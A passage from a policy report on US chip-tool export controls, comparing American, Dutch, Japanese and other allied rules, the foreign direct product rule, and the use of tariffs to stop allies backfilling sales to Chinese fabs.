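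A better test would compare American and Japanese sales of similar tools to the same marked fabs, before and after December 2024. If American sales fell and Japanese sales held up, the rule would be the obvious explanation. But that result would also weaken the case for the rule, because it would suggest that fabs can replace many of the American tools they lose. In an invented example, a fab spends $400 million a year on American tools and $600 million on Japanese and Dutch ones. If the rule cuts the American figure to $100 million and the allied companies sell $250 million more, the fab loses only $50 million worth of equipment, while American companies lose $300 million in sales. Some replacement of this kind is likely, because allied sales to companies off limits to American firms have grown before.

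The Huawei rule is much better evidence of what an FDPR can do than the tool rules of December 2024, because it had no general exemption for allies and Huawei had no other maker for its most advanced chips. TSMC decided within days to stop supplying Huawei, and lost a major customer as a result. Neither condition holds for the tool rules. They show that BIS can extend its jurisdiction to almost any tool, but they are little evidence of what would happen if it used that power against ASML.

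### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The US government has tried using such powers against European companies before. In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law, and President Reagan responded by barring American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply it with turbines and compressors, many based on General Electric technology. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

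The European governments refused to accept the extended ban. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying. France ordered Dresser France, a Texan company's subsidiary, to deliver its compressors. The European Community sent Washington a formal protest saying the measures violated international law. The Commerce Department retaliated by cutting Dresser France and other suppliers off from American goods, which forced the companies to break one government's law or another's. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, five months after extending it, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

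A Dutch court ruled on the legal question in September 1982. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French company with 2,400 strings of geophones (devices that detect vibrations in the ground) for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the American ban. The French buyer sued, and the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver.

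The court considered the main grounds on which international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad. A state may regulate its own nationals, but Sensor was a Dutch company even though Americans owned it. A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, but the court did not think this covered the foreign-policy aims behind the ban. A state may sometimes regulate conduct that has direct and unlawful effects on its territory, but the court found that a Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had no such effects in the United States.

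The judgment is a useful precedent for a Dutch company that wants to resist an American order, but it came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and concerned a private contract. The American government would also have a better security argument today, because it defends the chip rules as a way to keep China from building better weapons, whereas the pipeline ban was largely a protest over Poland. A court might accept that argument for advanced chips but reject it for an ordinary etcher that could equally be used to make chips for washing machines. The Dutch government also now controls many of the same scanners as the United States, whereas in 1982 it had not restricted the geophones.

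The exemption of 2024 avoided a repeat of this dispute. Every government that defied Reagan is on the list of thirty-three.

### The case for and against following the technology

The American legal argument is that foreign companies using American software or machines benefit from technology the United States could have kept at home, which gives it a continuing interest in what they make. In December 2024 BIS described the new rules as closing an inconsistency. It said American-made tools already needed licences to go to these fabs, so foreign tools that could not exist without American technology should need them too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS broad powers over items within American jurisdiction.

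The difficulty is how remote the connection to American technology can be. A German company that licenses American technology has at least agreed to conditions, but a Malaysian toolmaker whose valve supplier bought a chip from a Taiwanese packaging company that owns an American testing machine has agreed to nothing. International lawyers have no settled view of how direct the connection has to be, and few governments would accept the same rule in reverse. By similar reasoning, China could claim authority over any product containing Chinese rare earths. The Dutch foreign ministry has called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" during the current dispute, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026).

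Supporters can reply that a government's sovereignty doesn't entitle its companies to American supplies. The United States could refuse to sell parts to any company that ships tools to SMIC, and hardly anyone disputes its right to choose its own customers. On this view, the FDPR reaches the same result through a licence system, which at least lets companies apply. This reply works well against a company that buys directly from American suppliers, but less well against one that doesn't, since Washington would then be punishing it for a distant supplier's choice.

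Enforcement depends on whether a company has business or assets in the United States. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American hard drive maker, $300 million for shipping more than seven million drives to Huawei in breach of the FDPR. Its competitors had already stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate had to pay because its business is in the United States. BIS cannot easily fine a foreign company with no American assets, but it can put one on the Entity List or deny it American goods. A toolmaker that loses American parts, software and customers would probably not survive long.

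The Footnote 5 rule has almost no force against companies inside China. Read literally, it seems to require an American licence when a Chinese toolmaker sells a Chinese-built etcher to a fab in China with a Footnote 5 designation, because the etcher contains chips and the sale is a transfer within China. No Chinese company is likely to apply for one, and most of the large Chinese toolmakers are already on the Entity List. Evasion through intermediaries is the more practical problem. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged persistent efforts to evade its chip controls through shell companies, and even chipmakers with strong reasons to comply had trouble finding out what their customers were doing. A small toolmaker selling through a distributor would know even less about its customers.

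Allies may also trust the United States less if it uses these powers. A Dutch or Japanese official who agrees to a shared list of controlled tools wants to know that Washington will not impose a longer one a year later. Threatening to use the FDPR may win a quick concession but make the next negotiation harder. Negotiating without threats had also failed, however, as allied companies increased their sales to restricted Chinese buyers while the talks went on. South Korea's quick decision on Russia suggests that a clear condition and reward do less damage than an open-ended threat, because a government knows what it has to do and can present the decision as its own.

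American companies worry most that foreign customers will remove American technology from their products. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the change regrets that it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build a separate supply chain and advertise satellites without American components. He was arguing against the MATCH Act and two other bills, so he had reason to choose an example that turned out badly, but in 2013 Congress gave the president the power to relax the satellite rules.

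Satellites were easier to change than chipmaking tools, though. A satellite maker could just replace an American component with a European one, whereas a toolmaker would also need chips from factories that use no equipment from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA or any other company whose tools derive from listed American technology.

That protection is strongest in the short run. The more products Washington covers on the basis of a single chip, the more companies and governments would benefit from a production line without American tools. China is already spending heavily to build one for its own reasons. If it succeeds with ordinary chips, foreign toolmakers will be able to buy chips made without American tools, which they can't do today, and the one-chip test will start to weaken.

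## What the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers control

Washington exempted Japan, the Netherlands and most of Europe from its December 2024 rules on foreign-made tools, so the supplier's own government decides whether most allied tools and parts can go to a Chinese fab. The Dutch and Japanese governments require licences for a list of items that largely matches the American country-wide list. They have much less power over unlisted items.

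### Wassenaar and its substitutes

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, includes Russia. Its members agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government then enforces the lists under its own law and decides which licences to grant.

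Every member has to agree before the group adds an item, and it usually considers additions only once a year. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the process at up to three years even in favourable circumstances. The European Commission has complained that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Even if Russia were expelled, a list aimed at China would violate the founding document, which states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

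Governments that want tighter controls have therefore agreed on them in smaller groups and written them into national law. Officials sometimes call this "Wassenaar minus one", meaning the Wassenaar members without Russia.

In the best-known agreement on these controls, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States met in Washington in January 2023 and reportedly agreed to restrict certain lithography tools. The American Enterprise Institute describes the agreement as informal, and the three governments have never published its details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether each government is complying or whether the agreement requires updates to the controls.

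Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee the following month that the agreement put no limits on Dutch or Japanese citizens who help China make advanced chips, and no controls on named buyers or on building chipmaking tools in China. CSIS found the same gaps two years later.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a more formal substitute. It imposed new controls on several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items and added a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent technical controls on the same items. Companies can ship those items to and from these countries without applying for a licence each time. The requirement for equivalent controls is stricter than the test for the 33-country exemption.

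A country can qualify for the exception for some items and not others. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a table last modified on 2 December 2024, lists fourteen countries besides the United States: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom. All fourteen qualified for certain dry-etching machines, but only five, not including Japan, qualified for a type of mask used in EUV lithography. South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify for any items. BIS adds countries as they adopt the controls, so exporters should check the current table before relying on the exception.

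The European Union has made some of these controls binding on all its members. The Commission once said it lacked the legal powers for uniform export controls at EU level, but in September 2025 it added a group of items, including the best immersion DUV scanners, to the EU's common dual-use list. The Netherlands and others had until then controlled these items on their own. Since 15 November 2025, all 27 members have had to require a licence for exports of those scanners. Each member still decides whether to grant one, and CSIS points out that a government could approve every application.

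Cooperation on supplies has been easier. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch trade minister signed the declaration in Washington and lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same visit.

### The Dutch rules

EU law lets a member state add items to the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a regulation on advanced chipmaking tools published in the official gazette. Its licence requirement took effect in September 2023, and the government has since widened or revised it several times. The list in force since November 2025 appears in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris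 van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025).

The lithography entry shows how such lists work. It uses two measurements, and the first is the smallest feature the machine can print:

**Smallest feature (nm) = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the lens can gather. An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of about 1.35, which gives a resolution of 36 nanometres. A dry DUV scanner with the same wavelength and a numerical aperture of 0.93 gives 52 nanometres. The threshold is 45 nanometres, so the entry covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

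The second measurement is overlay, or how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. Printing a layer in several passes requires good overlay. The best scanners, with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, are now on the EU-wide list, while those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres are on the Dutch national list.

The national list also covers some deposition and cleaning machines, software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks, and inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on 300-millimetre wafers. Parts specially designed for the listed production tools, such as a replacement lens for a listed scanner, also need a Dutch licence, but a vacuum pump from a catalogue does not. One entry covers equipment that raises a listed scanner's output by 1% or more, so ASML needs permission even for fairly small upgrades.

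Dutch controls apply to every destination outside the EU, and the government has no equivalent of the US Entity List. Officials consider the buyer when they assess an application, so they can refuse a licence to sell SMIC a listed scanner. But if SMIC orders an unlisted Dutch machine, the exporter does not need a licence.

For listed tools, the policy can be as strict as the American one. ASML said in January 2024 that it did not expect to receive licences that year to ship its most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000 and above, to China, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. It expected the restrictions to reduce its equipment sales in China by 10–15%.

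The government can also restrict exports of unlisted goods for some end uses. These EU "catch-all" controls cover weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. A fab making phone chips doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. EU members may extend the controls to exporters who only have grounds to suspect such a use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that fifteen members had done so by May 2026, and Belgium had done so in part. The Netherlands and Germany, the most important EU members for chipmaking tools, had not.

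Dutch law on servicing may already be stricter than Dutch policy. The rules on services cover only the same weapons-related uses, so they don't stop an ASML engineer from working at an advanced Chinese fab. But the national list also covers the software and technology needed to use a listed scanner, and "use" in EU export law includes installation, maintenance and repair. An engineer who brought no controlled parts, software or know-how would need no licence, but it seems unlikely that anyone could repair a scanner without any of these.

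The Dutch government could therefore probably restrict much of ASML's servicing by refusing licences, without passing a new law. In 2024 there were reports that the government had declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines and supply spare parts in China. If so, the refusal can't have covered everything, because Dutch companies were still maintaining equipment in Chinese fabs in June 2026.

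### The Japanese rules

Japan's export controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The government tightened them under pressure from the United States and other allies after American intelligence discovered in 1987 that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. The act lets the government require licences for goods outside the international lists if exporting them could harm international peace and security.

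Japan used that power in July 2023 to control 23 types of chipmaking tool. In September 2024 it added scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest logic chips. In January 2025 the trade ministry, METI, announced 21 more items, including advanced chipmaking tools.

Like the Netherlands, Japan says its controls target no particular country. Its licensing policy was looser than Washington's from the start. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not refuse license applications by default. China still bought around half of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools in the first three quarters of 2024, according to CSIS.

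Japan's list of named foreign organisations covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. METI added 42 organisations to it in January 2025 and was planning a separate list of military buyers. In March 2025 CSIS found that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese chip or AI companies in the way the US Entity List does. Japan's end-use and service controls were equally narrow, so a Japanese company could supply an advanced Chinese fab with an etcher that was not on Japan's control list and send engineers to maintain it.

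Japanese controls also don't apply to goods made abroad, because Japan has no equivalent of the FDPR. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for three kinds of chipmaking chemical going to South Korea. A World Bank study cited by CSIS found that Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. A Japanese maker of valves or flow controllers could do the same under a new parts control if it had a factory abroad or could build one before its customers found another supplier.

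The table compares the three countries' rules. The Dutch column reflects the list in force since November 2025. The Japanese column relies mainly on CSIS's March 2025 survey, along with McGuire's November 2025 testimony to Congress and ChinaTalk's June 2026 account of servicing.

| Subject | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools | Licence for every buyer in China, normally refused | Licence for every buyer outside the EU, decided case by case; no EUV machines for China | Licence, decided case by case |
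| Older immersion DUV | Many models outside the country-wide list; licence for listed buyers and advanced fabs | Licence since September 2024, but large sales to China continue | Licence since July 2023 |
| All sales to advanced fabs | Licence for anything subject to the EAR | No general control | No general control |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence for items on the control list if the seller knows the use, and for nearly anything going to a listed company | Licence only for parts specially designed for listed tools | Licence only for parts specially designed for listed tools |
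| Servicing at advanced fabs | Licence for US persons, with an exception for employees of allied companies | No control on the work itself; licence for listed parts, software and technology | No control outside weapons-related uses |

### Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

Three other governments could undermine a joint control on parts, or make one work.

Germany's suppliers include Zeiss, which makes optics, and Hüttinger, which makes power supplies. Germany works under the same EU rules as the Netherlands and has its own national control list. It added wafer-inspection and dry-etching equipment to that list in July 2024. German officials told CSIS that they did this to align with the American controls, but that they regard their controls as applying to all countries in principle and that singling out one country would require sanctions. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials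 had asked Germany to stop Zeiss from shipping optical components to China, and that the German government was reluctant. Most Zeiss lenses that reach China arrive inside ASML's scanners anyway, and sending a lens from Germany to the Netherlands doesn't normally require an export licence because it stays within the EU.

South Korean companies make ceramic chucks as well as chipmaking tools. Until August 2024, South Korean law allowed the government to require export licences only for items that the international groups had agreed on. The amended law also recognises "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which seems to cover deals like the one of January 2023. South Korea had not used the new power for chipmaking tools by March 2025. CSIS attributes its caution to its reliance on exports and fear of Chinese retaliation.

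South Korea much more readily uses another tool, a law that requires companies to get government approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". The American chip industry's trade association reported that Seoul had often used this law to keep technology from going to mainland China. The law protects South Korean companies' competitive position, so it would be an awkward way to enforce an American security policy, but its use shows that Seoul will block transfers to China when it sees its own interests at stake.

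Taiwan is the only one of these suppliers that singles out China for a broad class of chipmaking tools, requiring a licence to export twelve categories of wafer-making equipment to China. Taiwan also keeps a list of named companies, to which it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. In October 2026 its economy minister said the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controls because of commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He didn't say when, and the additions he described did not include parts for chipmaking tools.

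### How much the gap is worth

The main evidence is the tripling, between 2022 and 2024, of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese buyers closed to American firms. McGuire took it from the investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which spent eleven months collecting sales data from the five largest toolmakers. Since the two companies' total revenue from China grew by only about half, these buyers' share of it at least doubled:

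**Change in share = more than 3 ÷ about 1.5 = more than 2**

The companies supplied the data, and the committee assumed it was accurate. The data covers fiscal years, and Tokyo Electron's ends in March while ASML's ends in December, so their figures for "2024" overlap by only three months. Neither problem seems large enough to make ordinary growth look like a tripling.

The definition of a closed buyer matters more, because the list of restricted companies grew during the period. Some of the committee's comparisons count buyers as closed only from the date of their listing. Suppose a Chinese fab bought $1 billion of Japanese tools every year and Washington put it on the Entity List at the start of 2023. Under that method, sales to closed buyers would rise by $1 billion in 2023 even though the fab's purchases had not changed. Following a fixed group of companies through all three years would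 avoid the problem.

The combined figure also mixes two kinds of sale. Tokyo Electron's etchers and deposition tools compete directly with those of Lam and Applied, so its extra sales may well have replaced American ones. No American company makes lithography scanners, so most of ASML's extra sales can't be backfill in the strict sense. Those sales still matter because a fab needs scanners to use its other tools, but they are weak evidence of how many orders American companies have lost to allied ones.

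American companies haven't been completely shut out. The committee found that in 2023 and 2024 Lam may have moved some sales from restricted companies to newer ones that had taken over the same role but that Washington had not yet listed. In the first months of 2025, non-American companies' sales to restricted buyers fell slightly, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell whether that was a turning point.

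The evidence is clearer for immersion DUV machines because they are easier to count. The American Enterprise Institute estimated that China bought about 90 in 2024 by applying China's 70% share of sales to the 129 machines ASML shipped worldwide, and valued them at $5–7 billion. China imported about as many in 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with the researcher Nick Brown, and over the two years it took nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. That is several times what it bought in 2021 or 2022.

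### How alignment slips

The allies' controls have usually been out of date within months of taking effect, because Washington keeps changing its own.

| American step | Allied response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first country-wide list | Japan in July 2023, the Netherlands in September 2023 | 9 and 11 months |
| October 2023: zero threshold for certain immersion scanners | The Netherlands in September 2024; Japan had already listed them | 11 months |
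| September 2024: new etching tools and other items | Eight countries, including Japan, matched the etching controls from the first day; the Netherlands in December 2024 | None to 3 months |
| December 2024: more tools | The Netherlands in April 2025; Japan announced new items in January 2025 | 4 months for the Netherlands |

The delays weaken the controls because they give Chinese buyers time to stock up. A Financial Times analysis of customs data found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, just before or as the first allied controls took effect, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. By November 2026 the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had enough DUV machines in stock for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

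The short delays of September 2024 suggest that the order in which governments act matters. Eight governments had adopted the etching controls by the time the American rule took effect, and companies in those countries got the licence exception at once. In October 2022 and October 2023, Washington acted first and asked its allies to follow afterwards. An ally asked to copy a finished rule has to find its own legal justification, consult its companies and explain to its parliament why the last agreement wasn't enough.

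Legal differences explain only part of the slippage. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their 2023 controls under existing laws, and Japan's was more than seventy years old. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers doesn't fully explain their hesitation, but leaves open whether American diplomacy or allied reluctance was to blame. Political will has been the main constraint on adding tools and specially designed parts to a control list. Controlling everything that goes to SMIC is harder, because the Dutch government would probably need new legislation or EU sanctions, and sanctions require every member state to agree.

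Companies also push governments in different directions. An American toolmaker that has already lost Chinese customers wants its foreign rivals to lose theirs too, while ASML and Tokyo Electron want to keep them. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue from China in 2025. Governments listen partly because they need the companies' technical knowledge. The Dutch government, for example, involved the affected companies in preparing its 2024 amendment.

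The cost of aligning changes over time. ASML expects only about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A new restriction would therefore hurt the company less than it would have in 2024, though the Dutch government's public position has become firmer since then.

China can also punish one ally at a time. When the Netherlands moved closer to the American controls in 2023, the Chinese ambassador warned of consequences. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, an October 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, also warns the Dutch that they are vulnerable to retaliation. An ally that tightens its controls bears all the retaliation, while all the allies share the security benefit and its competitors may pick up the lost sales.

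Japan has had more trouble with China recently than the Netherlands has, but the link to chip controls is uncertain. In early 2026 China placed 80 Japanese organisations on control and watch lists for dual-use exports, citing Japan's military capabilities, according to Anli Partners' *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, from Japan. Beijing called this a provisional anti-dumping measure, according to Chan and Yamaguchi's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (2026). These may be China's real reasons, but a Japanese official deciding whether to restrict more parts would have to consider that such measures could follow.

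### Repairing one gap: ASML's licences in 2024

The clearest example of the allies closing a gap came in September 2024, when the Netherlands took over licensing for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the two older ASML scanners that had needed American licences for certain advanced fabs.

The amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), added only one entry, for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. In the explanatory note, the government justified the change on Dutch security grounds, saying that such machines could help to make chips for advanced military applications. It published the rule on Friday 6 September and the rule took effect the next day, which gave Chinese buyers almost no time to place extra orders.

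This was easier than a general request to align because the Dutch had to add only one technical category to an existing regulation, and the American requirement lapsed once they did. ASML also gained, because it could deal with its own government instead of applying to a foreign one, and the Dutch government could present the change as its own decision.

The American licence requirement applied only to a limited number of advanced fabs, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for those. The Dutch requirement covers every buyer outside the EU, and officials decide case by case. The Dutch control is wider on paper but may be looser in practice.

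The explanatory note estimated that companies would apply for nine licences at first and about five a year after that. China imported roughly 90 immersion machines in 2025, the first full year under the new rule. Many of them were probably models that the new entry covers, because the better ones had been hard to license since early 2024. If the estimate of five applications was about right, each licence must cover a batch of machines, and the government must have approved most of what ASML asked for. These totals don't show whether the government refused sales to the fabs that the American rule had covered, because other Chinese fabs could have bought all 90.

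## Tariffs as pressure on allies and on Chinese tools

The AI Action Plan proposes using the FDPR and secondary tariffs if diplomacy fails to bring allied controls up to American ones. A tariff is a tax that importers pay when goods enter the country. Washington could use tariffs in four ways. A secondary tariff would tax all of a country's goods because its companies backfill. A narrower tariff would tax only the tools that allies sell to American fabs. Washington could also tax Chinese chips and tools, or lower an existing tariff for a government that promises to match American controls.

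The United States cannot use a tariff to block a sale from Japan to China, because an etcher shipped from Yokohama to Shanghai never reaches American customs. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) makes that sale illegal without a licence. A tariff instead makes Japanese sales to the United States less profitable, and it works only if that loss persuades the Japanese company or government to give up the Chinese customer.

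Two laws matter most. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce.

| Use | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary tariff for backfilling | Emergency powers until February 2026; now probably Section 301 | Washington has never imposed one over chipmaking tools |
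| Tariff on allied tools | Section 232 | The president has the finding he needs but has not taxed tools |
| Tariff on Chinese chips and tools | Section 301 | 50% on chips, with an increase due in June 2027; older duties on tools |
| Tariff relief for matching controls | Trade agreements | Malaysia has signed one but not ratified it |

### Secondary tariffs and the Supreme Court

President Trump introduced secondary tariffs in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies. In March he threatened a 25% tariff on any country that bought Venezuelan oil, but his administration never imposed it. In August he added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, which raised the total on many of them to 50%.

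India's purchases of Russian oil had fallen substantially by January 2026, and Trump dropped the extra tariff in early February as part of a trade deal. The tariff may have helped reduce the purchases, but the US sanctions imposed in October on Russia's two largest oil companies would have done so anyway. China bought more Russian oil than India but faced no such tariff, and it could cut off rare earths that American factories needed. The one clear case therefore involved a country with less power to retaliate.

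On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority held that regulating does not include taxing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Trump then ended his IEEPA tariffs, including one on countries that supplied oil to Cuba, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

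IEEPA still lets the president "prohibit" imports. In principle he could use it to ban Dutch machines from the United States, but not to put a 10% tariff on them. Few people would believe a threat to ban ASML's scanners, because American fabs cannot work without them.

Trump first replaced the lost IEEPA tariffs with a surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows at most 15% for 150 days. Since July 2026 the administration has relied on Section 301. That month USTR imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, and on 25 November it proposed more on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) concludes that the two sets together effectively replace the IEEPA tariffs.

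Section 301 could probably support a secondary tariff for backfilling, but it would be slow. USTR would have to investigate the country, find its practice unreasonable and show that it burdens American commerce. USTR could point to the orders that Lam and Applied lost to Tokyo Electron, but the country would answer that US export controls caused those losses. USTR opened the capacity investigations in March 2026, and its deadline for final action is 11 March 2027.

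The courts may narrow Section 301 too. Importers are challenging the forced-labour tariffs at the Court of International Trade, partly because USTR made no separate findings for each country. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) notes that the court heard the case on 30 September and had not ruled by late November. USTR wrote fourteen notices for the capacity tariffs, each with its own findings. A tariff aimed only at Dutch or Japanese backfilling would also need findings about that country, so this objection would have little force against it.

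Under USTR's capacity proposals, Japan and the European Union would face tariffs of up to 15%, or 20% if USTR considers their commitments and the continuing talks unsatisfactory. If those commitments covered export controls, the extra five percentage points would work like a small secondary tariff. But USTR's stated complaint is about factory capacity, so using the higher rate to punish sales to SMIC would risk a lawsuit.

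### Tariffs on allied tools

The legal groundwork for a tariff on allied tools dates from 14 January 2026, when Trump issued a proclamation accepting the commerce secretary's finding that imports of chips and chipmaking tools threaten national security (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The secretary had found that the United States makes too few advanced lithography and etching tools to meet its own demand.

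The tariff that followed is a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and does not cover chipmaking tools. It exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the taxed goods as chips not intended for use in the United States. These are mostly chips bound for other countries, such as the Nvidia chips that must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can collect the duty when the chips enter the country.

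The commerce secretary recommended following trade negotiations with a second phase of broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with reductions for companies that invest in American production. Trump wrote in the proclamation that he might include tools. Section 232 lets him act if the negotiators reach no agreement within 180 days, and that period ended in July 2026. The administration has been slow since then. The commerce secretary's update on data-centre chips was due on 1 July, and *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found that it had not been published by late August.

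In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. A deal with Taiwan is the model for the exemptions. While building an American plant, a Taiwanese company can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity tariff-free, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported on 26 November that Washington had still not published the broader rate, in *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

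A tool tariff on this model would do little to stop backfilling, even if imposed. A toolmaker could earn its exemption by building a factory in Arizona and keep selling to SMIC. To prevent this, Washington would have to make the exemption conditional on limiting sales to China, and the January proclamation contains no such condition.

USTR also left most tools out of its November proposals. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*, TSMC would pay no new tariff on ASML's lithography machines for its American fabs, although some parts of chip-testing equipment would be taxed. The administration has now passed up two chances in a year to tax allied tools, probably because American fabs would pay much of the tariff.

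### Tariffs on Chinese chips and tools

USTR opened its case against China's chip industry in December 2024. A year later, its *Notice of Action* (2025) reported the finding that China targets the industry for dominance, including chipmaking equipment. The resulting tariff covers eighteen customs categories of chips, silicon and wafers, but no tools. It starts at 0% and rises on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. Chinese chips are already subject to a 50% tariff under an older Section 301 action, and the new tariff will apply in addition.

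The United States has generally charged a 25% duty on Chinese chipmaking tools since the first Trump administration. The proposed capacity tariffs would add to that duty, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). The general ceiling for Chinese goods would be 20%, and Mint reports a rate of up to 10% for technology products. USTR could raise the rate to 40% if China does not address USTR's complaints.

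These duties hardly affect Chinese toolmakers today, because the toolmakers sell nearly all their machines at home and very few to American fabs. The duties may later keep a company such as NAURA from using low prices to win its first American customers. They don't make it harder for NAURA to buy Japanese parts.

The chip tariff could reduce demand for tools, since a Chinese fab that sells fewer chips needs fewer machines. But most Chinese chips enter the United States inside other products. A Chinese chip in a router assembled in Vietnam falls outside the eighteen categories, so the importer pays no chip tariff on it.

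### When would a toolmaker give in?

Suppose Washington tells a toolmaker to stop certain sales to China or face a tariff on its American sales. If only money matters, the toolmaker gives in when refusing costs more than obeying:

**T × A × U > M × C**

- T is the tariff rate.
- A is the share of the tariff that the toolmaker absorbs by cutting its prices. The American customer pays the rest.
- U is the toolmaker's yearly sales in the United States.
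- C is the yearly sales to China that it would have to give up.
- M is the profit it makes on each euro of those Chinese sales.

ASML's finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. ASML's operating income was about 35% of its revenue in 2025, so each euro of lost sales would cost it about 40 cents of operating income. The calculation below therefore estimates M at 40% for both companies and for sales in both countries.

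In 2024 ASML earned about 36% of its revenue in China and about 16% in the United States. In the year to March 2025, Tokyo Electron earned about 42% in China and about 10% in North America. Assuming a 40% profit margin on its Chinese sales, ASML would lose €14.40 of profit for every €100 of total revenue by leaving China (0.4 × 36). A 25% tariff on its American sales would cost it €4 even if it absorbed the whole tariff (0.25 × 16), so it would refuse to leave China.

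A higher tariff would not change ASML's decision. The company makes only €6.40 of profit on its American sales (0.4 × 16), so it would rather leave the American market than lose €14.40 in China. When profit margins are equal in the two markets, a tariff works only if the toolmaker sells more in the United States than it would have to give up in China.

The table also includes a demand that covers only a quarter of sales to China, an invented figure meant to represent a ban on supplying advanced fabs. For 2026, the table uses ASML's forecast that China will account for about 20% of its sales and the assumption that the American share stays at 16%.

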